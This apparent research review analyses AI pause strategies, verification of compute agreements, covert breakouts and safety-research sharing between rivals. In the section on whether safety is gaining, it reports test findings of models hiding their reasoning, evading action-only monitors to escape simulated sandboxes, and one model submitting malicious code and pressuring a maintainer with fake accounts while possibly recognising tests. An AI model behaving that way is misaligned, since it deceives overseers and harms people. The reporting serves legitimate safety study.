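Even when both changes favour waiting, starting at once is only 3 points worse. Starting too late can be much worse. If research is equally productive whenever it is done and its findings last, a pause that begins after about month 17 of the 18 raises the total risk, because the current system is already very dangerous by then and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer.

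The fact that existing systems stay dangerous during a pause is a decisive objection to pausing near the end of the takeoff, but a weak one at the start. In Gan's scenario, waiting a year at the start adds only about 2 points of risk, because the first systems are fairly safe and research makes them safer. Slowing down without stopping also adds risk if safety research achieves nothing. Stretching the takeoff from 18 to 30 months then raises the risk by 5.4 points, because the lab spends longer at every dangerous level.

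The two models differ mainly on whether developers can safely confine a finished system. Bostrom assumes they can confine it while they study it. In Gan's model, the newest system is already in use and can cause a catastrophe during the pause. Waiting to pause until the real system exists makes sense if confinement works, but otherwise researchers are studying the system when it could do the most harm.

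A pause planned for late in a takeoff can also easily start too late. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, capability reaches its halfway point only at month 15, and three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months. An organisation that planned to stop at month 15 but took two more months to agree would lose nearly all the benefit. More capable AI could also put biological weapons within reach of more people before defences improve, which Carlsmith sees as another reason to stop early. Unless governments have good evidence that confinement works, stopping somewhat too early looks safer than stopping too late.

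### Is safety gaining on capability?

Some of the best recent evidence is discouraging. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, the working they write out before an answer. They are also better at controlling what that reasoning shows when asked to. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

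Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November that models' ability to reason without writing their reasoning down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. This suggests that researchers lose oversight partly because models become more capable. A pause in pretraining should slow that loss and give researchers a more stable set of models to study, although it wouldn't restore the oversight already lost.

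There are also signs that models are behaving better. In a test by the institute in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that newer Claude models attacked less. But these models also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may come from recognising the test.

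Automated research could change the rate of safety progress more than anything else. Amodei argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago, but Gan points out that this doesn't give a regulator a number to rely on. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but think its effect on capability is less clear.

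Automation can speed up both safety and capability research, so without a slowdown it may not help safety catch up. During a pause, developers could use it for safety alone, which is a good reason to expect a year's pause now to improve safety more than one in 2023 would have. But people have to be able to check the work, since an AI that can hide its reasoning could also hide flaws in its safety research. The institute's findings suggest that such checks are getting harder.

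## What would keep a pause from being broken in secret?

A pause gives safety researchers time, but it gives the same time to any rival that carries on. A country that pauses needs to know how fast a rival could catch up, whether it has paused alone or under an agreement that rivals might be breaking in secret.

### How long can a leader stop alone?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leading country whose rival is six months behind. If the leader stops, the rival takes about 12 months to catch up, whereas a rival that kept pace without copying would take six. Copying at first supplies 81 percent of the modeled rival's progress and closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month. As the gap shrinks, there is less left to copy, and the rival has to cover the last stretch with its own, much slower research.

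The AI Futures Project relies on the same effect when it argues that pacing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

The 12 months is an assumption, however. Gan took the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments and chose a rate of copying that fits them. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a pause by the United States alone might gain only around six months.

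A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead with very little research. In Gan's example, it can cut the share of its computing power used for capability research from 50 percent to about 0.9 percent. This is enough because, at equal capability, the rival's research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed, and research speed grows only with the square root of computing power. But the rival would come so close that the leader would have almost no time to react to a surprise.

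Better security and export controls would allow a longer unilateral pause, but neither would make it last for years. Halving the rate of copying raises the time a rival needs to catch up from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the rival's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

### The temptation to cheat

Gan then supposes that both countries agree to pause for 36 months. Surviving is worth 1 and the prize is worth 4, as in the payoff table. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

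| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The pause is a prisoner's dilemma, so it needs enforcement. Each country pays for monitoring, which may detect a breakout in time to respond. If it does, the other country resumes development, and the country that cheated gets only a payoff of 1.0, the same as in a race.

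Monitoring has to be strong enough to deter cheating. A side that cheats gets 1.0 if the other side discovers the breakout in time and 3.2 if it doesn't, while a side that complies gets 2.5. Cheating is therefore no better than complying once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 percent. With a response window of 12 months, monitoring that would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme is enough.

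A country also won't pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. At the price Gan assumes, the 31-month standard costs 0.86, and the fastest monitoring either country would pay for finds a breakout in 18 months on average.

A 32 percent chance of discovery deters a government that weighs the payoffs as in the model. But if a government cheats anyway, its breakout would succeed 68 percent of the time. Catching nine breakouts in ten would reduce each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. Even with good monitoring, both countries may race if each expects the other to.

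### Why time runs out

Companies keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later advances faster, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. The response window shrinks, and deterrence requires quicker and more expensive monitoring:

| Months into the pause | Response window | Average time to find a breakout, to deter it | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
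|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after discovering a breakout, it has two months less to respond, and the agreement holds only until month 10.9. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start.

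If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8. By then so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a rival could catch up. By the same reasoning, a shorter pause of about 25 months would hold throughout, even at the full monitoring cost. Negotiators could also require faster detection as the pause goes on. A promise to find any breakout within ten months is enough at the start, but a year later a rival would overtake the leader before the breakout was found.

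Gan says that the values of survival and the prize are not based on evidence, and the price of monitoring is just as arbitrary, so the dates are only illustrations. The result that the window shrinks is sounder, because it requires only that computing power grows and that a rival can use it. How much it matters depends on what makes a breakout decisive. Gan assumes that overtaking the paused leader is enough. If the follower must instead finish the takeoff first, a breakout by this follower achieves little, because the leader restarts after 36 months and still finishes first.

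### Closer rivals

The agreement is harder to keep between nearly equal countries. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. That is more than either country would pay for at full price, but not at half price.

If the two sides are also equal in capability, any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead, and how long the agreement holds depends on how large a lead is decisive. The agreement holds until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, but it never holds if six months' worth is enough.

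The United States currently has far more computing power than China, partly because American export controls restrict China's access to the best chips. In Gan's model, a gap like this gives the leader more time to respond to a breakout.

But it may also make the follower more tempted to cheat. Gan assumes that a pause preserves the share of the prize that each country would expect from a race. If the leader's share is 55 percent instead of 50, the follower gains less from cooperating, and the agreement holds only until month 10.8, or month 2.9 if the share is 60 percent. A treaty could offset this by promising the follower more than it would win in a race, but the leader would have to agree to give up part of its advantage.

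### When the threat to race is empty

The agreement relies on a country's threat to resume racing if it discovers a breakout. The threat is credible under the payoffs above, since racing yields 1.0 and waiting yields 0.6. Those payoffs assume that a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, while Gan's main scenario puts the risk at 80 percent.

Half the prize is then worth only 0.4 on average, which is less than the extra 0.6 that development costs. The leader would therefore rather wait than race, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken. Because the rival knows this, no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout.

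Safety research during the pause makes a later race less deadly, so the threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, monitoring has become too expensive. The voluntary agreement therefore holds for only about four months, and something else has to protect the pause for the first six. If a full-speed takeoff is much safer, with a 25 percent risk, the threat is credible from the first day, but the pause is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

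These results depend on a return to racing being the only punishment for breaking the pause. The MIRI draft relies instead on diplomacy, sanctions and, if those fail, other ways of disrupting the offender's project. A country can impose sanctions without taking an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. But sanctions might not stop China or the United States, and using force against a nuclear power carries a serious risk of its own.

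### What inspectors would check

Most verification proposals start with computing power. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that it is measurable and that only a few companies have enough for frontier work. The MIRI draft and the AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, also start there but differ on nearly everything else.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than several near-frontier models of 2025 needed. It would ban further training of existing models above 10²³ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval.

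To enforce the pause, the coalition would monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would take two years at full capacity to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

Plan A aims to manage AI development rather than prevent it. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes it as an arms control deal that lets each country take its time without fearing that the other will race ahead. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing power, and the world temporarily stops new training runs. Development later resumes under joint rules.

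Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes the next stages. The two countries raise a common ceiling on capability until AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Then they pause a second time, from 2035 to 2040 in the published scenario, and use those systems for alignment research.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | No superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades | Gradual progress, then a pause at the level of top experts |
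| Chips | Monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100s | Nearly all AI chips in data centres open to the other side's auditors |
| Training | Fixed limits | A shared ceiling that rises |
| Research on better algorithms | Forbidden if it leads towards superintelligence | Allowed but published |

Both plans have to address research because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a dangerous project needs. The MIRI researchers would ban this research and verify the ban through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

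Plan A would have companies publish their algorithms so that nobody could hide a breakthrough. But a hidden project could use those algorithms too.

### Can anyone verify it yet?

Inspectors could begin with simple methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that they visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for visits, but the MIRI researchers consider this technology immature and think owners could evade it.

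Satellites provide another check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared official announcements with images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates. It found inconsistencies, so governments would be unwise to rely on declarations alone.

It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Training requires them to exchange huge updates to the model, while serving customers mostly involves sending text. Inspectors could therefore limit how fast each rack may send data. At 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need more than a day to send one full update for a model with a trillion parameters. Methods that compress the updates would make this limit less effective.

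*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that record the traffic between machines. Inspectors would pick samples at random and repeat the computations in an isolated facility to see whether the results match. Sampling reduces the work. If 1 percent of the recorded computations broke the rules, and inspectors could recognise a violation, checking 300 would give them a 95 percent chance of catching at least one.

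Such checks could expose a company's algorithms or its customers' data to a foreign power. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to verify compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so the true burden of monitoring is probably greater than it is in the model.

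The difference between using a model and training it is also becoming less clear. In much of today's training, a model attempts problems and learns from its graded answers. A company could collect such answers from customers' use of the model on monitored chips, then train on them elsewhere. The AI Futures Project proposes banning companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and relying on auditors and whistleblowers to catch violations.

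Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concludes that it is feasible to verify some AI agreements, but that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. A pause in frontier training largely avoids those obstacles, because the training takes place in large data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology should be ready in one to two years. A pause that started sooner could use cruder rules, such as requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.

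### Hidden chips and open breakouts

Plan A's developers estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, a secret project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is one of the plan's weakest estimates, and *Additional research for Plan A* says that the developers had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

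Still, accounting for most of the chips would help a great deal. In Gan's model, a cheat can use its whole research programme. If it could use only 1.5 percent of its computing power but still copied as fast, the same equations give a catch-up time of about 33 months instead of 12. As long as no new chips reached the secret project, only better algorithms would shorten that time during the pause, and they would do so gradually. Controlling new chips could therefore do more for a five-year pause than better detection alone.

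Inspections can't prevent an open breakout, in which a country expels the inspectors and uses all its chips. The MIRI researchers point out that destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give the world a decade or more to respond, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. Plan A would put some new data centres in third countries, or fit them with kill switches that the rival controls, so that neither side could keep the new capacity if the deal collapsed.

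### Countries that stay outside

The MIRI researchers expect that if only the United States and China paused, the next-closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. They propose offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for joining, and denying chips and chipmaking equipment to those that refuse. Plan A would also offer countries that join a share of the wealth that AI creates.

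Denying chips is strong pressure as long as a few companies make nearly all of them. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. It isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international nuclear inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The MIRI researchers suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

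Pressure on outsiders gets weaker as algorithms improve, so the limits would have to tighten. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could tighten them immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, either the United States or China could veto the change. A deadlock would leave the old limits in place while better algorithms made them less effective each year.

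### Is a pause impossible?

Some critics think that no pause agreement can last. Rivals usually keep agreements because cheating would lose them the benefits of future cooperation, but whoever builds superintelligence first might never need to cooperate again. A secret project could also look like ordinary safety research until it succeeded. On this view, a government that can't rule out such a project has to race to build superintelligence first.

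Gan's game is a partial answer. It has only one round, so it doesn't depend on the parties expecting to deal with each other for a long time, and a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating. If the agreement limits all large training runs, inspectors also don't have to judge what a project is for.

People who argue for racing also tend to assume that the winner survives. In the payoff table, a side that breaks a joint pause would lose more in a catastrophe than it could gain by winning, so uncertainty isn't automatically a reason to race.

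The critics have a stronger argument about algorithms. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a seventh, roughly two years of normal progress in one step. Another jump like that could make a small, unmonitored cluster dangerous with little warning, and counting chips would not reveal it.

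Politics may be a bigger obstacle than technology. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that China's leaders see AI as a way to maintain social stability and strengthen the state. They support international work on AI safety but insist on sovereignty and on developing their own technology. Friedman also doubts that an American president could quickly take charge of the AI companies, reorganise their data centres and commit the country to ten years of foreign inspections.

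Astral Codex Ten replies that China has reason to accept a deal because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. That seems plausible, but it makes the deal less appealing to Washington. The MIRI researchers list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their proposal, and they say neither government is worried enough to sign it now.

A critique of Plan A titled *AI 2040* objects that the plan has no procedure for making decisions. The plan describes in detail how governments would see each other's computing power, but not how they would settle disagreements. This is a serious gap because two governments could agree about every chip and still disagree about whether the next model is safe. The MIRI draft does have a decision procedure, but it consists mainly of mutual vetoes.

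Rivals have reached verified agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons, after nine years of intermittent negotiation. In 1989, American officials assessing how to verify the treaty distinguished between detecting a violation, judging how much it mattered and having time to respond. Gan's response window relies on the same distinction.

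The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. The MIRI researchers think even one such failure would be intolerable with superintelligence, so an AI treaty would have to do better than the most successful nuclear one.

Even agreements that work can end for unrelated reasons. START and its successor, New START, lasted for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and New START expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, by Astral Codex Ten's count. Plan A's supporters therefore want to finish the work a pause is meant to allow within a decade or two, before the agreement ends.

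## Can rivals share safety research, and does sharing slow the race?

Countries or companies would still have safety research to do during a pause, and they could share it with or without one. Sharing should make each side's AI less dangerous, but it can also make racing more attractive, because a race becomes less likely to end in disaster.

### Why companies do too little safety research

Safety research is largely a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it. If two companies race under the payoff table, with Y = 1, Z = 4 and a risk of 10 percent from each, each has an expected payoff of 2.43. If one of them develops a method that halves the risk from any system that uses it and keeps the method secret, its payoff rises by about 0.14. If it also gives the method to its rival, its payoff rises by about 0.28, because a disaster at the rival would destroy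 it too.

A company that expects its rival to race anyway should therefore give the method away. The difficulty is funding its development. If the method costs 0.4 to develop, it is worthwhile, because the two companies together gain about 0.56. But neither gains enough to pay the whole cost, and each would rather wait for the other to develop it. The real funding shortfall is probably larger, because the method would also make everybody else safer, and a company that cares only about its own payoff ignores that benefit.

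Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the shortage of safety research is worst in exploratory work. Companies have good reasons to refine methods that improve their products, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. They have less reason to search for new kinds of AI with provable safety guarantees, because the search costs a great deal before it produces anything and rivals can copy the result.

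Trout wants governments to make frontier developers insure themselves against catastrophes, ideally through a single insurer they jointly own. The insurer would fund safety research, and the developers would share the cost through their premiums. Trout works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in this remedy, but the diagnosis is standard economics. Trout acknowledges that an insurer wouldn't pay for research into entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its customers' products. That research may be where money is shortest.

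### Research that gives something away

The example assumes that the method affects only safety. RLHF made models more useful as well as better behaved, so a company that gives away a method like it also helps its rival to compete. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, set out four dangers of working with a rival country on safety:

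- The work could advance the most capable AI everywhere.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country that shares.
- It could reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a power grid.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then apply these tests to four areas where people have proposed or begun cooperation. They judge the first two areas in the table less challenging than the other two, but don't rank the areas within each pair.

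| Area | What could go wrong | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of verifying claims about AI systems and data centres | Inspectors learn about a rival's hardware, or one side builds in a way to fake compliance | Less challenging |
| Shared protocols, such as safety frameworks and definitions of an AI incident | Countries bend the standards to suit their own companies | Less challenging |
| Shared infrastructure, such as research software and computing power | A rival uses it to build more capable systems | More challenging |
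| Evaluations of what models can do | Testers reveal how to get more out of a model, or what they know about weapons | More challenging |

The danger of sharing evaluation methods is easy to underestimate. Testers must get the best performance they can from a model to find out whether it could help build a weapon, and the same techniques make it a better product. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their reasoning models.

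How much rivals reveal by working together depends more on the specific project than on the type of research. Countries can share general testing software, such as the British government's Inspect, without revealing much, but a joint test of AI models' cyberattack skills could expose a great deal. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide.

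The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Early versions were simple enough to explain without disclosing how the weapons worked, and each country was safer if the other's weapons couldn't go off by mistake.

Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperation and leave its benefits to later work. Verification would probably compare well on benefits too, since a pause between countries that distrust each other depends on it. Alignment research isn't among the four areas, although it may do the most to lower the risk from each competitor. The example of RLHF suggests that parts of alignment research would be awkward to share.

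### What rivals share today

Much safety research is already public. Any competitor, including those in China, can read OpenAI's study of models that reason without writing their reasoning down and the UK AI Security Institute's tests of monitoring. American and Chinese scientists also work together. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety research, though most of that research has no foreign co-author.

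Governments cooperate more closely with allies than with rivals. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The American and Chinese governments held talks on AI that May, and in November they agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both countries also took part in a 30-country scientific report on AI safety. They had to agree on a summary of public research, but they did not have to reveal any of their own.

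OpenAI says the leading American companies have begun to cooperate as well. On September 15, 2026, Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), Lehane compared this to airlines helping each other with safety. The other two companies didn't immediately comment, and it's unclear from Lehane's remarks whether the three exchange research results, test each other's models or mainly discuss policy.

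The companies also seem to disagree about the law. Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. Amodei's essay three days earlier had asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warns that fear of an antitrust case may deter companies from joint testing, exchanging information and pooling resources, even where the benefit is clear.

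A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would remove part of that fear by letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. Claims Journal reported in September that lawmakers had added the bill to the annual defence bill, but that no AI proposal was likely to pass before the end of the year. The exemption covers information sharing, so it wouldn't settle whether companies may agree to slow down.

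Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The six companies that signed September's White House accord each promised to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls by the end of January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company could meet every deadline without telling its rivals anything they could use. Bucknall and colleagues would call the agreement coordination, in which parties pursue the same goal separately, rather than collaboration, in which they work on it together.

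American nuclear operators went much further after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, does research and spreads best practices. Operators must belong to the institute to buy insurance from the industry's mutual insurer. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, might be an early version of such an institute but is still very far from being one. The nuclear institute also had the backing of a regulator that could revoke a licence, and the planned AI body would have no such backing.

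### How free sharing can undo a pause

Suppose rivals share everything they learn about safety, whether or not anyone has paused, and this cuts the risk from each racer from 50 to 25 percent. With Y = 1, Z = 4 and no residual risk, each side's payoffs change as follows:

| Outcome for one side | Without sharing | With free sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2.5 | 3.75 |
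| It is left behind | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both race | 0.75 | 1.69 |

Sharing safety research lowers the chance that a race between both sides ends in catastrophe from 75 to 44 percent. But it also turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. A side now gets 3.75 by racing while the other pauses, which is more than the 3 it gets from a joint pause, so the pause is no longer self-enforcing.

Whether sharing leaves the sides better off depends on what they would have done without it. Sharing more than doubles their payoff if they would have raced, but cuts it by almost half if they would have paused. The two effects balance when the chance of a joint pause without sharing is about 42 percent. Anyone who thinks a voluntary pause is less likely than that should favour free sharing even in this example, which is the least favourable to it.

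At the lower risks that most experts estimate, a pause needs enforcement with or without sharing, and free sharing makes enforcement harder. Suppose, as in Gan's agreement game, that a side caught cheating in time gets only the payoff of a joint race. When each racer's risk is 25 percent, a 36 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating. If sharing cuts the risk to 10 percent, the required chance doubles to 72 percent, because cheating offers a larger gain and the race that follows discovery is less of a punishment.

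That result is uncomfortable, but it doesn't mean that less safety knowledge would be better. The same cut in risk lowers the chance that an all-out race ends in catastrophe from 44 to 19 percent, which is a large benefit if no agreement is available. The payoff table also omits an opposing effect from Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which faster safety progress can make pacing easier to sustain because companies that pace themselves give up less growth.

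### A fix that arrives too early

Safety research can also change when somebody launches a dangerous system. Under the stopping rule for a launch, humanity should wait until the risk falls to m/(m + k), where m is the background hazard and k is the rate of safety progress. If m is 0.1 percent a year and k is 10 percent, that threshold is about 1 percent.

A government that thinks mainly about its own survival faces more dangers than humanity as a whole, such as losing a war or falling to a coup. If it puts its background hazard at 1 percent a year, it will launch an AI system once the system's risk falls to about 9 percent. Suppose the risk today is 15 percent and, without outside help, the government would wait five years. If somebody publishes a fix that immediately cuts the risk to 9 percent, the government will launch now, although the system is still far too dangerous for humanity.

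The launch is no riskier than the one it would have made five years later, but humanity loses five years in which rivals might have agreed on a pause or voters might have replaced the government. If those years would have changed nothing, publishing the fix did no harm. A fix that cut the risk from 15 percent to below 1 percent would also do no harm, because the launch would then be safe enough by both a selfish actor's standard and everyone else's. The worrying case is a partial fix that meets only the selfish actor's standard.

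Methods that speed up research are safer to share than a single fix. If a shared tool doubled k to 20 percent, the same government would wait until the risk fell to about 5 percent, because each further year of waiting would achieve more. It would launch after nearly six years instead of five, at about half the risk. This assumes that the government recognises how much faster the research has become and that no rival is about to launch first.

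### Sharing only with those who pause

Rivals could instead share their research only while they all keep to a pause. This lowers the residual risk without making an immediate race safer. Suppose each racer's risk is 50 percent and the residual risk is 20 percent. A joint pause is then worth 2.4 and racing alone is worth 2.5, so either side would break the pause. If shared research cuts the residual risk to 5 percent, the pause is worth 2.85 and neither side gains by breaking it. In general, the pause is self-enforcing when the racing risk is above a threshold, which this cut lowers from 52 to 43 percent.

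Gan finds a similar effect in the model of a two-country pause, in which the follower normally learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. Gan adds a term to the agreement that commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. The follower could do this research itself, but getting the leader's results would clearly be faster. When both countries have equal safety knowledge, the risk after a 36-month pause falls from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of 32 percent.

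Gan then applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk under a joint pause in the agreement game. The pause becomes more valuable and cheating less attractive by comparison, so the agreement holds until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. The last column below uses Gan's formulas to show what would happen if the research lowered every risk by the same proportion, whether or not the countries paused.

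| | No sharing | Safety knowledge matched only during the pause | Research shared regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if both pause | 10% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Risk if one advances | 20% | 20% | 13.6% |
| Risk if both race | 40% | 40% | 27.2% |
| Chance of timely discovery that deters cheating | 32% | 27% | 43% |
| Shortest response window that works | 6.9 months | 5.4 months | 12.6 months |
| Agreement holds until | Month 18.9 | Month 25.5 | It never starts |

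The response window is only 12 months at the start, so with unconditional sharing, enough monitoring isn't feasible even on the first day. The two countries race at a risk of 27 percent instead of pausing at a risk of 10 percent. The same research therefore either extends the agreement by more than six months or prevents it, depending on the terms of sharing.

The estimate of six extra months is less reliable than it looks. In the agreement game, Gan subtracts 3.2 percentage points from an assumed level of risk. In the takeoff model, matched research removes only 0.7 points, because the risk after a 36-month pause is already low. Each point extends the agreement by about two months, so 0.7 points would add only about a month and a half. Checking the safety programme also costs money, and the benefit disappears if it raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

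Sharing is also hard to make conditional in practice, because nobody can take knowledge back. Gan assumes that a country that breaks out of the pause returns to its own safety programme, but it would keep what it had already learned. In the payoff-table example, the pause is no longer self-enforcing if a cheater can use the shared research to lower its own risk from 50 percent to below 43 percent. A real agreement would probably fall somewhere between the last two columns of the table. The parties could release their results in stages, so that a cheater would always lose access to later ones.

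The threat to stop sharing may also be empty. If one side has paused and its rival is racing with a 50 percent risk, the paused side gets 0.5 by withholding its research and 0.75 by sharing research that halves the risk, so it is better off helping the cheater. The rival can work this out in advance and may expect to get the research even if it cheats. The parties would need a way to bind themselves, such as a joint institute whose rules cut off any member that breaks the agreement.

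Such an institute could also share things that are easier to withdraw than knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues discuss an international computing cluster for safety research, which a member could lose access to overnight. But they place shared computing power in the riskier half of their comparison, since a rival could use it to build more capable systems. Protocols and verification methods are less risky to share but much harder to use as a reward, because they work only if everyone has them.

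### When a warning speeds up the race

A company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model can warn the people who would have to defend against it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) examines what happens when a competitor hears the warning too. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders fix the flaws. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Whatever its purpose, competitors also learned from the warning that Anthropic had a model good enough to find the flaws.

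Public records can't show whether OpenAI changed its plans in response, but Ding cites another case in which it reacted to news of progress. OpenAI says it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

In Ding's model, a company has verified evidence of a danger and decides whether to publish it. A warning gives the company's rival a reason to hold back, because the danger is real. It also gives the rival a reason to speed up, because dangerous abilities are more common in advanced projects and the warning therefore suggests that the company is ahead. Companies that are ahead have more to lose if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. The rival knows this and treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of progress than a test result the company had to publish.

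Ding proves that if a company's only reward for warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt both it and its rival, its warnings always lower the expected risk of an accident, even if they sometimes make the rival speed up. Warning costs the company money and may shrink its lead, so it would keep quiet unless the warning reduced the risk of an accident by more than the rival's speeding up increased it.

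The guarantee can fail if the company has other reasons to issue a warning. Publicity, a subsidy or legal protection could make a warning worthwhile for the company even when the warning raises the total risk. The guarantee can also fail when an accident would mainly hurt outsiders, if the warning protects the company's own customers while the faster race endangers everyone else.

Ding's numerical example shows how a reward can help and then do harm. A public warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up raises it by 4. Warnings therefore reduce the risk as long as the rival speeds up less than three-quarters of the time. The rewards are in arbitrary units, and the last column averages over all projects, including the large majority that never issue a warning.

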